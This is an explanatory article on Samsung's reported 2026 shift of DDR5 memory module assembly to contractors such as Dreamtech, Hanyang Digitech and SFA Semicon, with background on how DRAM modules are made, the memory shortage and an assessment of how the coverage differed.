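# Samsung's 2026 outsourcing of DDR5 memory module production

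## How a DDR5 memory module is made

DDR5 is the current standard for DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of PCs and most servers. DRAM holds the programs and files a computer is using, and loses its contents when the power goes off. In a desktop PC, it usually comes on a memory module, a narrow circuit board with a row of black chips that plugs into a slot on the main board. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, of South Korea, and Micron, of the United States, make most of the world's DRAM.

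In September 2026 the Korean trade outlet The Elec reported that Samsung would have contractors in India, Vietnam and the Philippines expand its DDR5 module production, and use its own Korean packaging sites for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that AI processors need. Some coverage presented the move as protection for PC buyers, and some as a way to make more HBM. To judge between these explanations, readers need to know that module assembly is the last step in making memory and costs far less than the earlier steps.

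Making a DDR5 module takes four stages. The memory maker builds DRAM circuits on silicon wafers to produce bare chips, called dies. A packaging line seals each die in a case with contacts on the outside. A test line removes the faulty packages. Finally, an assembly line solders the rest to a circuit board and tests the finished module.

### Making the dies

A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across. Memory makers buy blank wafers from specialist suppliers, who grow a single large crystal, cool it over days and slice it. In the fabrication plant, or fab, machines build up circuits on the wafer layer by layer. They lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive liquid, project a pattern onto it through a mask, etch away the areas the pattern leaves exposed, and clean the wafer. At some stages, machines also fire boron or phosphorus ions into the silicon to change how it conducts.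 This process produces a grid of memory cells, each with a transistor and a tiny capacitor whose charge represents one bit. The charge leaks, so a DRAM chip has to refresh its cells constantly and loses its data when the power is off.

Micron's *Introduction to Fabrication* (2025), a set of training slides, puts the time for all this at 45 to 140 days. Making one memory chip can take more than a thousand steps and dozens of masks. *RAMageddon* (2026), an article in AIChE's chemical engineering magazine, says a wafer might spend three to four months in the fab and explains that wafers move in batches and wait at each station. A manufacturer that starts extra wafers in January may therefore have no extra chips to sell before spring.

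The last step on the wafer is probe, which tests every die electrically and flags the ones that fail. Micron's example die measures 7.5 by 5 mm, and more than a thousand fit on one wafer.

Fabricating the DRAM chips is the most expensive step in the supply chain. A fab holds hundreds of machines in rooms with filtered air. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) cites a South Korean plan to spend $471 billion by 2047 on 16 new fabs for Samsung, SK hynix and others, an average of about $29 billion each. A fab project can take five years or more to come online, according to the same paper. The big DRAM makers fabricate their chips in their own plants.

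### Packaging the dies

A saw cuts the wafer into dies, and those that passed the probe test go on to packaging. A bare die is fragile, and its micrometre-scale contacts are far too small for the millimetre-scale connections on a circuit board. The package protects the die and links its contacts to larger ones that fit the board. Inside the package, the die sits on a substrate, a small layered base with internal wiring. Fine wires or solder bumps join the die to the substrate, a plastic shell seals the assembly, and solder balls on the underside will later connect it to the board.

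Micron's *Intro to Memory Packaging* (2025) compares the two ways of making the inner connection. Over 80% of integrated circuits use wire bonding, which is cheap and adapts easily to dies of different sizes, but long wires slow the signal. The flip-chip method places the die face down on solder bumps. This makes the connections shorter and denser but costs more, and changing the die often requires a new bonding pattern.

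Packaging lines also depend on other firms for materials such as substrates. The Korean company Haesung DS makes substrates for DDR5 packages and has reportedly added the Chinese memory maker CXMT as a customer (Wang, 2026, *Haesung DS lands CXMT as DDR5 substrate customer*). A packaging line can run short of substrates or dies even when it has plenty of machines.

### Testing the packages

Test machines check that each packaged chip works. Some chips then go through burn-in, a period under harsh conditions such as high heat, so that weak ones fail before they leave the factory. The DRAM chips that pass are ready for soldering.

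Packaging and testing probably take some weeks. ECIA, an American trade association for electronic components, says the whole manufacturing cycle of a chip takes from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months. Subtracting Micron's 45 to 140 days in the fab leaves roughly six weeks at either end of the range for packaging, testing and transport. This estimate is crude because ECIA's figures cover all kinds of chips.

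These plants are expensive, but they cost far less than a fab. Ubergizmo's *Samsung Offloads DDR5 Module Output To Shield PC Market From AI Shortages* (2026) mentions a $1.5 billion plant that Samsung is developing in Vietnam to test older kinds of memory. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute 19% of the whole chip industry's value added to wafer fabrication and 6% to assembly, test and packaging.

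Chipmakers do some of this work in-house and give some to outside assemblers, contractors that package, test or assemble chips for them. The packaging and test contractors are known as OSATs, short for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, mainland China and Taiwan had 58% of the world's capacity for this work in 2022. Governments in Southeast Asia have been trying to attract more of it.

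### Assembling the module

Manufacturers attach chips to the board using surface-mount technology (SMT), in which machines place components on the surface of a circuit board and solder them there. Almost all modern electronics are made this way. *How is Memory Made?* (Froelich, 2019) describes the process at Micron. The boards arrive in sheets of several identical copies. A stencil lets sticky solder paste through only where a component will sit. A pick-and-place machine uses marks on the board to find its position, then places the chips in a few seconds. The sheet then passes through an oven, where the paste melts. The surface tension of the liquid solder keeps the chips aligned, and the joints harden as they cool.

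A machine then separates the sheet into modules, and staff inspect them by eye. Many modules are also X-rayed, because the joints are hidden beneath the chips. Automatic testers check speed and function, and some modules receive an electronic label that the PC reads when it starts.

Most of the skill goes into the soldering conditions and the tests. Crucial, Micron's consumer brand, warns that modules soldered in a badly run oven can pass their first test and degrade later. Burke's *We visited V-Color in Taiwan to get an inside look* describes hundreds of test stations running around the clock at a factory that makes modules for several large brands. Because soldering is quick, a plant's output may well depend more on the number of testers than on the number of placement machines.

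Assembling memory modules requires far less investment than fabricating chips. Hanyang Digitech, one of Samsung's contractors in Vietnam, spent over 31.5 billion won (somewhat more than $20 million) on automating its existing assembly lines in the first half of 2026, according to Ubergizmo. A new factory would cost more, but nowhere near the $29 billion of an average Korean fab.

Module assembly is cheap to enter, so many kinds of company do it. Micron makes its modules from start to finish, including the DRAM. Kingston, a large module brand, buys its chips. An old AnandTech tour of its Taiwan plant found four floors of surface-mount lines and no wafer production. Finished chips arrived by truck or plane, and the plant mounted them on modules. Other brands own no lines and pay a factory such as V-Color's to assemble their modules.

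### What is on the board

JEDEC, the industry's standards body, sets the electrical and mechanical requirements for the ordinary desktop module in its *DDR5 Unbuffered Dual Inline Memory Module (UDIMM) Common Standard* (2025). The module has 288 contacts and runs at 1.1 volts. Because companies follow JEDEC's rules, a module from one company fits a main board from another. Besides DRAM, a module carries several support chips. The table draws on product pages from Rambus, which designs such chips, and on a Micron data sheet for server modules.

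| Part | What it does | PC module | Server module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRAM packages | Hold the data | Eight in a common 16 GB type | Ten in a 16 GB type with error correction |
| Circuit board | Carries the parts, the wiring and the gold edge contacts | Yes | Yes |
| Power-management chip (PMIC) | Supplies the chips with the voltages they need | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration chip (SPD hub) | Stores the module's settings and links the computer to the other support chips | Yes | Yes |
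| Register chip (RCD) | Passes commands, addresses and the clock signal on to the DRAM | No | Yes |
| Separate temperature sensors | Report heat along the board | No | Two |
| Clock driver | Strengthens the clock signal | Only on the newest, fastest types | No, the register chip does this |

In earlier generations, the power regulator sat on the motherboard. DDR5 moved it onto the module to fit more speed and capacity into the same power budget, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Companies that assemble DDR5 modules therefore need a steady supply of power-management and configuration chips as well as DRAM.

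The capacity of a module follows from its chips. Memory makers count a chip in gigabits and a module in gigabytes, and a byte is eight bits. Kingston's *KVR56U46BS8K2-32* (2022), a data sheet for a pair of 16-gigabyte PC modules, lists eight chips per module, each of the type "2G x 8-bit". Such a chip has about two billion addresses with eight bits at each, so it holds 16 gigabits:

8 chips × 16 gigabits = 128 gigabits, and 128 ÷ 8 = 16 gigabytes.

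The eight chips work in parallel and deliver eight bits each, so the module passes 64 bits to the processor at a time. The server module described in Kingston's *KSM56R46BS8-16MD* has ten chips of the same type. The two extra chips hold check bits that let the computer detect and correct errors, and they don't count toward the module's stated capacity of 16 gigabytes. A server module of this type therefore uses a quarter more DRAM than a PC module of the same stated capacity.

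The number of good dies on each wafer limits how many modules can be built. A wafer that yielded 1,000 good 16-gigabit dies would fill 125 of the PC modules or 100 of the server modules, and a more efficient soldering line would not change either number. Both types of module use the same kind of chip, so data-centre buyers compete directly with PC makers for supply.

### HBM and SSDs

HBM also begins as DRAM on a wafer, but its production differs from a module's at the packaging stage, where the maker stacks several dies and connects them with metal pillars that run through the silicon. The stack sits right beside an AI processor and sends it data through far more connections than would fit on the edge of a module. HBM doesn't plug into a slot and needs no module assembly. The main difficulty is in the packaging, and TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025) attributes HBM's high cost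 to the complexity of making it. *Samsung Onyang* (Sean, 2026) puts the cost of the HBM packaging hub that Samsung is building at Onyang, South Korea, at 46 trillion won (roughly $30 billion), including 40 trillion won for tools. The total is about what a fab costs.

Unlike a memory module, an SSD (solid-state drive) stores files for the long term. It uses NAND flash, a type of memory chip that keeps its data without power. Its final production stage is still much like a module's. A surface-mount line solders packaged flash chips and a controller chip to a board, and testers check the result. A contractor equipped to make one product therefore has much of what it needs to make the other.

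### Why memory became scarce

Memory ran short in the autumn of 2025, when companies building AI data centres began to buy more than the makers could supply. They needed HBM for their AI processors and ordinary DDR5 modules for the servers around them. DRAMeXchange, a memory-market service of the research firm TrendForce, estimated in May 2024 that HBM took 60% more wafer area than other DRAM products and that only 50 to 60% of the output was usable. Each wafer a maker moved to HBM therefore removed more ordinary memory from the market than it added in HBM.

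In October 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with Samsung and SK hynix for its Stargate data centres, under which it expected to buy 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. AIChE treats this announcement as the trigger for the shortage, and the timing fits. The news probably prompted other buyers to secure supplies while they could, since wafers that OpenAI hoped to buy later could not have reduced stocks that same month. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported in November that the PC brands Asus and MSI were stockpiling modules.

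By then the shortage had spread well beyond HBM. Wallace Kou, head of the storage-chip company Silicon Motion, described severe shortages of hard drives, DRAM, HBM and flash all at once, which had "never happened before". He said manufacturers were rationing their output among industries, with most of it going to AI and AI servers. Even the server companies expected to receive far less than they had ordered. Memory makers had planned to free some capacity for HBM and DDR5 by retiring DDR4, the previous generation, but TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* noted that they were still making it because scarcity had driven its price above DDR5's.

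The makers had few quick ways to produce more chips. Even in a fab with spare capacity, new wafers would take months to become chips, and a fab approved that autumn might not open until 2030.

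## What was reported in September 2026, and how firmly it is established

The shortage was almost a year old when The Elec reported that Samsung planned to have contractors expand its module production. By 19 September the story had appeared in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, sometimes under headlines that described Samsung as handing over all DDR5 production. The more detailed accounts say only that contractors will do more of the final assembly. None reports that Samsung will stop making DRAM dies.

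### How the story spread

The first follow-ups came on 16 September. Shortly after noon in Taipei, the trade daily DIGITIMES published Hsiao (2026), *Samsung reportedly pushes conventional memory modules to partners in Vietnam and India*, which described Samsung as handing contractors "the growth in its commodity memory module business". Less than three hours later, the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) published a short news item, *三星电子据报将新增DDR5内存模组产能全部交由外包* ("Samsung reportedly to outsource all new DDR5 module capacity"). Later that afternoon, SamMobile, a site devoted to Samsung products, published Farooqui (2026), *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM*.

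Sites further from the Korean chip industry then reported the story. On 17 September the Russian site iXBT published *Память Samsung, но не от Samsung* ("Samsung memory, but not from Samsung") by Dexter (2026), which lists SamMobile as its source. Ubergizmo published an article on 18 September that linked to The Elec. TechRadar published *Samsung is betting suppliers can handle conventional memory* by Udinmwen (2026) on 19 September. The Ukrainian site gagadget published *Samsung позбувається DDR5* ("Samsung is getting rid of DDR5") by Дорошенко in seven languages.

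This long list of articles adds little evidence because much of it repeats earlier coverage. If The Elec misunderstood the plan, the sites that relied on it repeated the mistake.

### Growth, or the whole business?

TMTPost, which gives the most exact description, reports that Samsung plans to have its packaging and test partners build all the *new* capacity for conventional memory modules. The products are DDR5 modules for PCs, servers and laptops, along with SSDs. Hsiao also limits the change to growth, and Ubergizmo refers to "expanded production". Dexter makes a slightly less sweeping claim than TMTPost, that Samsung will place more orders with its partners instead of expanding its own production.

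The word "new" matters because outsourcing only the growth in module production would stop modules from taking up more of Samsung's floor space but free none of the space they already use. Suppose, with invented figures, that Samsung's own lines assemble 100 million modules a year and the company wants 120 million. If contractors take only the growth, they assemble 20 million, and Samsung's lines carry on as before. If they take over the whole business, they assemble all 120 million, and Samsung can clear its lines for something else.

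The coverage is inconsistent about whether Samsung is outsourcing only extra orders or existing work too. Dexter writes that Samsung will send extra orders outside and use the freed capacity for HBM, which makes sense only if some existing work leaves as well. Ubergizmo reports that Samsung is converting conventional lines at Cheonan and Onyang to HBM and sending DDR5 assembly and testing machines from Onyang to SFA Semicon, a packaging and test contractor with a plant in the Philippines. This suggests that some existing work is leaving. In the chip industry, "assembly" can mean packaging a die as well as soldering a module, so SFA Semicon may be taking on some packaging too. Most likely, contractors will get all the growth in module assembly and some of the packaging and testing that Samsung used to do in Korea. None of these reports says how much existing work is moving.

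### Samsung still makes the chips

Several headlines left out the word "module", which is the main limit on what was reported. Farooqui's title refers to "DDR5 production". The full headline on Dexter's article says Samsung is transferring production of DDR5 memory to other companies, although the text is about modules. The mismatch is greatest at gagadget, where the headline says Samsung is getting rid of DDR5 but the article's summary mentions only the transfer of DDR5 modules to partners in Asia.

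The contractors in these reports do packaging, testing and module assembly, and they depend on Samsung for the dies. A reader could easily conclude from such headlines that other companies would now manufacture Samsung's memory chips, which would be a far bigger change because those companies would need their own fabs.

On 31 July, Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* that Samsung had shut an older flash-memory fab at its Hwaseong campus in South Korea, moved the equipment out and begun to expand DRAM production there. Chen expected general-purpose DRAM capacity to rise by about 15% by the end of 2026. Ordinary memory modules use general-purpose DRAM, so Samsung would have had little reason to add this capacity if it planned to abandon DDR5.

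The expansion may also explain why Samsung would need more assembly capacity. Making more general-purpose DRAM means more chips to package, test and, for the share sold as modules, solder to boards. None of the September articles makes this connection, but it fits a plan mainly about growth.

### How the accounts differ

The articles also vary in how certain they make the plan sound. Ubergizmo wrote that Samsung "has decided" to outsource. A day later, Koumpouras (2026) wrote in *Εφιάλτης με τη Samsung να εξετάζει outsourcing της παραγωγής RAM*, on the Greek site Techmaniacs, that Samsung was only considering it. TechRadar gave Udinmwen's article several titles for different platforms, including one in which Samsung "is pushing" production outside its factories and another in which it "could follow Micron".

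| Date in September | Source | What goes to contractors | How certain | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Hsiao | Growth in the commodity module business | "Reportedly" | HBM has taken over Samsung's packaging space |
| 16 | TMTPost | All new capacity for conventional modules, plus SSDs | A reported plan | Samsung's own capacity goes to HBM and other high-value products |
| 16 | Farooqui | "DDR5 production" | "May" | To make HBM, which sells for more |
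| 17 | Dexter | More of the DDR5 module work | Samsung "plans" it | To free lines for HBM |
| 18 | Ubergizmo | Expanded production of DDR5 modules and SSDs | "Has decided" | To shield the PC market, and to concentrate on HBM |
| 19 | Udinmwen | DDR5 and SSD production | Varies with the title | To free factory space for HBM |
| 19 | Koumpouras | "RAM production" | Under consideration | Samsung's turn to HBM |

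No new information explains why some reports are more certain than others. Ubergizmo's firmer wording came two days after Hsiao's "reportedly", but its article cites no announcement or filing that would justify the change. Ubergizmo, Dexter and TMTPost quote nobody from Samsung, either confirming the plan or declining to comment. Citing South Korean sources, Dexter adds that Samsung has already asked its contractors to expand their lines faster and invest more. If so, the plan had moved beyond discussion by mid-September.

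### Why Samsung would do it

Of these accounts, only Ubergizmo's presents the plan as an effort to protect PC buyers, opening with Samsung "trying to shield the PC Market" from the shortage. It links to The Elec for the decision to outsource but gives no source for this motive. It also says the plan gives Samsung room in its Korean factories for HBM and a better chance of good yields on future generations of it. According to the article, Samsung can keep supplying consumer DDR5 and SSDs while pursuing these gains.

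The scope of the plan also counts against the PC explanation. TMTPost's list includes server modules as well as PC and laptop modules, and none of these accounts mentions Samsung reserving any of the new output for PC makers. If Samsung mainly wanted to protect PC buyers, it would probably have set some aside for them. Koumpouras reached the opposite conclusion from Ubergizmo, calling the possible outsourcing a "nightmare" and linking Samsung's shift to HBM with DDR5 shortages and soaring prices.

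The other accounts stress HBM, which is plausible economically. HBM sells for more than ordinary memory, and Ubergizmo notes that its packaging needs dedicated in-house resources, while contractors can readily solder modules. If space at the Korean sites is limited, Samsung earns more by using it for HBM.

A second DIGITIMES article, *Samsung looks to outside suppliers as HBM boom shifts priorities* (Wang, 2026), presents the sourcing decisions as part of a wider change at Samsung. The company has long made much of what it needs in-house, from chips to finished phones. Wang argues that its businesses are becoming more selective about relying on each other as each pursues its own customers, profit margins and capacity. On that view, a memory business with limited packaging space would outsource low-margin work even without a PC shortage.

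HBM is therefore the better-supported motive. Samsung may also want to keep its PC customers supplied, and more module capacity abroad would fit that aim. But the claim that this was the plan's purpose comes from one article, which gives no source.

### Contractors already made these modules

Samsung was extending an existing practice. Dexter notes that the Korean company Dreamtech was already mass-producing DDR5 modules in India and that Hanyang Digitech was making them in Vietnam. The Korean company directory Komachine lists Hanyang Digitech as a maker of server and PC memory modules "in collaboration with Samsung", including DDR4 and DDR5. The entry is undated and doesn't show when the arrangement began.

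Dreamtech's move into memory goes back at least two years. Lee (2024), in *Dreamtech builds electronics, medical device factory in India*, reported in July 2024 that the company had built a factory in Greater Noida, near Delhi, and expected to start making DRAM modules and SSDs there in the last quarter of that year. Lee doesn't name the customer but says the factory is 27 km from Samsung's Indian subsidiary. The factory was built more than a year before the memory shortage began, so the shortage can't have been the original reason for building it.

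SFA Semicon's history also supports this. Its Philippine plant, which tests general-purpose memory and assembles modules for servers and PCs, is the company's largest by revenue, according to the Korean financial outlet Edaily. SFA Semicon had record sales in 2022, then went into a long slump. Edaily attributes the slump to major customers that entered the markets for DDR5 and HBM3, a generation of HBM, late and so were late to outsource their general-purpose memory. On this account, SFA Semicon had been waiting years for such work, which would come once memory makers' own lines filled up with HBM.

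These sources establish that contractors were already assembling modules, but not what share of Samsung's modules they assembled. Without that share, nobody can turn "all new capacity" into a number of modules or say how much more Samsung will depend on its contractors.

### The November follow-up

On 12 November the Korean outlet Newsway returned to the subject in *삼성, 국내는 HBM·해외는 범용 메모리···후공정 역할 재편* (신, 2026), whose title begins "Samsung: HBM at home, general-purpose memory abroad". The article describes the same division of work, with Samsung upgrading its Korean sites for HBM and other advanced packaging and moving the final testing of general-purpose memory to Vietnam and other overseas locations. Newsway connects the change to surging demand for AI chips and limited capacity for packaging and testing. It gives lower production costs and better technology as the reasons, but not protecting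 PC buyers.

Newsway supports the broad outline of the September reports but doesn't confirm the outsourcing of DDR5 modules. Its main overseas example is Samsung's own plant in Thai Nguyen province, Vietnam, so work moved there would leave Korea without being outsourced. The plant is for testing, which comes before module assembly, and Ubergizmo's list of its products includes DDR4 and flash memory but not DDR5. Newsway expects the plant to open in stages from 2027, so even this part of the move had not begun by November 2026.

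## The assembly plants in India, Vietnam and the Philippines

The contractors in the September reports, Dreamtech, Hanyang Digitech and SFA Semicon, are all South Korean companies that have long worked for Samsung. Dreamtech assembles modules in India, and Hanyang Digitech does so in Vietnam. SFA Semicon packages and tests the chips, and its Philippine plant also makes modules.

Outsourcing extra soldering lets Samsung avoid building more surface-mount lines, while outsourcing packaging and testing moves machines out of its Onyang site and makes room there for HBM.

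| Plant | Main memory work | When the new capacity opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dreamtech, India | Module and SSD assembly | September 2026, by the company's own target |
| Hanyang Digitech, Vietnam | Module assembly | Probably by mid-2026 |
| SFA Semicon, South Korea | Chip packaging and testing | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| SFA Semicon, Philippines | Chip testing and module assembly | In phases, mostly from the second quarter of 2027 |

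### Dreamtech in India

Dreamtech, founded in 1998, makes small circuit-board assemblies for phones and smartwatches. It has supplied fingerprint-sensor modules for Samsung's phones since 2016, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Dreamtech to expand into India’s semiconductor modules*. Samsung's *Supplier List* includes Dreamtech's plant at Bac Ninh, in northern Vietnam.

Dreamtech's memory business began with its factory in Greater Noida, which opened in June 2024, making phone parts for Samsung's Indian operation. Lee puts the factory's cost at 85.1 billion won, then about $61.5 million. Maeil Business Newspaper reports that about 40% of Dreamtech's investment in India went into memory lines, which would be around 34 billion won if both sources are counting the same investment. Dreamtech was aiming to sell 100 billion won of DRAM modules and SSDs a year from 2025.

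The factory does board assembly. Cleanroom Technology's *Dreamtech Electronics India chooses Mirae Construction India* describes the building as a surface-mount plant of 24,122 square metres. New Projects Tracker's *Dreamtech to start manufacturing chip modules* (2024) lists surface mounting, testing and "packaging" among the plant's tasks. "Packaging" here most likely means packing finished modules for shipment, because Dreamtech receives its chips ready to solder.

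On 28 July 2026, seven weeks before the outsourcing story spread, Dreamtech announced that it would spend 25.4 billion won (about $17 million) on more module lines at its Indian plant and on the utilities and computer systems to run them (Kweon, 2026, *DREAMTECH Makes a Bold Move in the Semiconductor Sector*). It aimed to finish the lines by September. Dreamtech was also moving manufacturing out of South Korea to Vietnam, India and other countries, while keeping research and customer support at a new base in Dongtan, near Seoul.

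The announcement confirms that Dreamtech is expanding, but Kweon's account of it gives no output figure. Ubergizmo reports a target of more than 50 million modules a year but cites no company filing for it. It also reports that Dreamtech is converting its "Noida Plant 1" to make only memory modules.

Fifty million modules a year is about 95 a minute, day and night. Placement machines could plausibly keep up if the plant had enough lines, but testing would need a lot of equipment. If each module spent ten minutes on a tester (an invented figure), the plant would need about 950 test positions in constant use.

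The announced spending of 25.4 billion won also looks small for a target of 50 million modules a year. It comes to about 500 won, or 34 cents, per module of yearly capacity. Dreamtech may already have had much of the capacity, or Samsung may be lending it machines, as it does with SFA Semicon. Dreamtech may also expect to reach 50 million well after September. The company has not published an output figure, so 50 million is best treated as a goal.

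It is also unclear which factory is Plant 1. The 2024 factory is in Greater Noida, a separate city next to Noida, and neither Lee nor Maeil Business Newspaper gives it a number. If this factory is Plant 1, using it only for memory would mean moving the phone parts elsewhere.

### Hanyang Digitech in Vietnam

Hanyang Digitech has its head office in Hwaseong, the city where Samsung is expanding DRAM production. Besides memory modules, it sells internet phone terminals and medical equipment. Morningstar's *Hanyang Digitech Co Ltd* lists 64 employees, probably counting only the Korean parent company, since a module factory would need many more.

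The company has made modules abroad for longer than Dreamtech. It set up its Vietnamese subsidiary in 2019 to mass-produce server and PC modules, according to Komachine. Over time it has shifted from PC modules towards high-capacity server modules. Samsung shares module-making technology with it, and Samsung's chip division has given it several supplier awards.

Like Dreamtech's 50 million, the figure of over 31.5 billion won for the first half of 2026 comes only from Ubergizmo, with no filing to support it. The amount is believable because it is close to what Dreamtech announced for its own lines. Automation raises a plant's output without necessarily adding lines, and Ubergizmo doesn't say how many modules the plant makes or how much the spending will raise output.

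If Hanyang Digitech finished the work on time, the faster lines were running before the September reports appeared. But the company has spent years moving towards server modules, so it would probably use much of the extra capacity to supply data centres rather than PC makers.

### SFA Semicon in South Korea and the Philippines

The evidence is better for SFA Semicon, and some of it predates the story in The Elec. *SFA Semicon Co., Ltd. to Benefit from SamsungElectronics’ DDR5 Outsourcing* (Shin, 2026), published on 1 September, summarises a forecast by the Korean brokerage SK Securities. SK analyst Lee Dong-ju wrote that a major SFA Semicon client had begun reorganising its Onyang site to make room for HBM and was sending more DDR5 packaging and testing to contractors. Shin identifies the client as Samsung. The forecast doesn't rely on the September coverage, and it supports the claim that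 existing work is leaving Onyang.

Shin and Ubergizmo disagree about where the machines are going. Ubergizmo reports that both assembly and test machines are moving from Onyang to the Philippines. Shin reports that only the test machines are going there, and that the packaging machines are going to SFA Semicon's Plant 1 in South Korea. Shin's account is more convincing because it gives a separate timetable for each transfer and fits the work the plants already do. Plant 1 already packages and tests memory for mobile devices, while the Philippine plant handles testing and modules. Some of the DDR5 work that Samsung is outsourcing will therefore stay in South Korea.

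The move to Plant 1 had begun by 1 September, and SK Securities expected mass production to start in the fourth quarter of 2026. It forecast more than 120 billion won (about $80 million) of additional DDR5 revenue for SFA Semicon in 2027. The company's total revenue in 2022, its best year, was 699.4 billion won.

The transfer to the Philippines is slower, with Samsung sending the test machines in four phases. Testing there brought in only about 2 billion won in August. SK Securities expected monthly revenue from it to reach 17 billion won in the second quarter of 2027, after SFA Semicon completes the second phase of construction at the site.

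The Philippine subsidiary is also expanding its own test capacity. SK Securities expected this capacity to be worth 20 billion won a month in 2027 and 30 billion in 2028, which would leave SFA Semicon well placed to win further orders from Samsung.

All these amounts are a brokerage's forecasts. SK Securities estimated that SFA Semicon was still losing money in the third quarter of 2026. The predicted operating profit of 78.5 billion won for 2027 would beat the company's 2022 record by about a quarter. Shin (2026) reported in *SFA Semicon Co., Ltd Rises Over 4% on Expectations of Benefits* that the shares were up about 5% shortly after trading opened on the day of the forecast.

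### How the contracts work

According to Maeil Business Newspaper, workers at Dreamtech's plant receive the chips, assemble them into modules, test the modules and supply them to Samsung, which then sells them. A module from Greater Noida should therefore carry Samsung's label and reach buyers through the same channels as one from Samsung's own lines.

Electronics assemblers usually work under either consignment or turnkey contracts. Under consignment, the customer keeps ownership of the chips and pays the assembler a fee for its work. Under a turnkey contract, the assembler buys the parts and includes their cost in the price of the finished product. The choice matters a great deal in a shortage, because a turnkey assembler has to finance the DRAM it buys and could lose heavily if prices fall before it delivers.

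Samsung and Dreamtech haven't published their terms, but Dreamtech's 2024 forecasts make consignment more likely if the target of 50 million modules is real. The company hoped that its Indian business would eventually bring in around 500 billion won ($362 million) a year, and it expected memory to provide about 40% of its combined phone and memory revenue there. Memory would then bring in at most about $145 million a year. If Dreamtech bought the chips and charged a hypothetical $50 for each finished module, it would reach that revenue with fewer than three million modules. Spread over 50 million modules, the same revenue would be about $2.90 each, which is much closer to a fee for labour and testing. The comparison is rough because Dreamtech made the forecasts two years before the 50 million target appeared.

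SFA Semicon's terms are clearer, at least for equipment. Shin explains that the machines from Onyang are "consign" equipment, the industry's term for machines that the client lends free of charge. SFA Semicon avoids the cost of buying them and the yearly depreciation. Samsung clears space at Onyang without scrapping working machines, and it can presumably negotiate a lower fee because SFA Semicon has no equipment costs to recover.

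The contractors also do much of the testing. SFA Semicon tests packaged chips, and Dreamtech and Hanyang Digitech test the finished modules. Samsung can still set the tests and decide whether a new line is good enough to start. An older report, Newsbytes.PH's *Korean semicon firm starts flash memory chip production in Clark*, describes this kind of approval at SFA Semicon's Philippine subsidiary, in the Clark Freeport Zone north of Manila. The plant had to complete trial and certification runs and get its customers' approval before it began commercial production of a new type of flash storage for phones. If Samsung requires the same for DDR5, a machine moved from Onyang will stand idle or make only trial batches for a while before it adds to supply.

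### Samsung's own test plant in Vietnam

Samsung owns the Thai Nguyen test plant, so the plant isn't part of the outsourcing. The site is next to the company's phone factories, about 60 km north of Hanoi. Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung plans $1.5 billion chip testing plant in Vietnam, document shows* (2026) draws on a proposal Samsung sent to local authorities in April. Samsung planned to invest 39 trillion dong ($1.5 billion) and open the plant in November 2027. Construction had begun by late May, when Reuters reporters visited. Samsung declined to comment.

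The plant is for older memory, including the low-power DDR4 used in phones, so it does not directly add to the outsourced DDR5 capacity. It could help indirectly if Samsung moves the testing of older chips there and uses the freed test lines in South Korea for other work.

In April, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Bets on Vietnam with $4B Chip Packaging Push* (2026) had cited a larger figure from Bloomberg, which reported that Samsung would build a $4 billion packaging plant in phases, starting with $2 billion. In the proposal that Reuters saw, Samsung said it might reinvest up to about $2.5 billion of the plant's profits, "if any", in a second factory. Added to the first $1.5 billion, this would match the $4 billion total, but the larger part depends on profits from a plant that hasn't opened.

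The proposal puts the plant's annual capacity at 153.3 billion gigabits of DRAM and 255.6 billion gigabits of NAND. The DRAM figure looks too high, because at 128 gigabits per 16-gigabyte module, it would be enough for about 1.2 billion modules a year, or 24 times Dreamtech's target. Samsung may have counted chips more than once if they go through several tests, or the units may be wrong.

Reuters expects the plant to help ease the global memory shortage. The plant can't help before the end of 2027, and after that it will help only if makers of older memory have more chips than they can test.

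### Risks for Samsung and its contractors

Samsung's most obvious risk is poor quality, because customers will hold it responsible for a faulty module even if a contractor soldered it. Samsung has asked its contractors to expand faster, according to Dexter. Haste makes the hidden soldering faults that Crucial warns of more likely, since a new line needs trained staff and carefully adjusted ovens before it works reliably. The September coverage contains no reports of defects at any of these plants.

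Of the three companies, Dreamtech has the shortest record in the memory business, but it has hired Lee Sang-jae, who knows Samsung's standards, to head its new chip division. He was an executive vice president for design and test technology in Samsung's DRAM development laboratory and, according to Kweon, also vice president for quality in its test and packaging business. Hanyang Digitech has years of experience with Samsung's modules, and SFA Semicon is receiving machines that have already done the same work at Onyang. These are good reasons to expect acceptable quality, but expanding rapidly is still risky.

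The contractors depend heavily on Samsung. Komachine reports that Samsung accounts for a large share of Hanyang Digitech's sales of both modules and SSDs. Samsung is also a major customer of Dreamtech's phone business. In 2024 Dreamtech expected to make 20 to 25% of the phone modules that Samsung's Indian subsidiary needed each year. If Samsung moved production out of India, Dreamtech's factory there could lose both its memory and phone work.

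Dreamtech is looking for other customers. In July it was preparing to mass-produce AI data centre and server products for large clients in the Americas, and it was running quality tests with other companies. Orders from these companies would make it less dependent on Samsung but would use some of the new capacity, so Samsung may not receive all of the Indian plant's modules even if output reaches 50 million a year.

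SFA Semicon made an operating profit of 62.9 billion won in 2022. A slump followed because customers changed their product schedules, and the company could do little about it.

If demand for memory falls, the cost will differ by contractor. SFA Semicon doesn't own the machines from Onyang, so it won't have to pay for them while they stand idle, though Samsung could presumably take them back. Dreamtech and Hanyang Digitech are investing their own money and need years of orders to recover it. They could use their surface-mount lines for other electronics, as Dreamtech already does with phone parts, but memory testers are harder to repurpose.

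A fall in demand could reach the assemblers quickly because buyers would first use up the modules they already have. In 2023, when DDR5 was still new, The Asia Business Daily reported that SK Securities expected higher DDR5 production to bring packaging and testing companies work immediately, because makers and customers did not have much stock to sell first, as they did with DDR4. PC brands have been stockpiling modules since 2025, so DDR5 may no longer have this advantage when the shortage ends.

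The plants could also run short of work while demand is still strong. If Samsung moves more wafers to HBM than it adds for DDR5, the contractors will have too few chips for their new lines.

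## How Samsung's Korean packaging sites are being turned over to HBM

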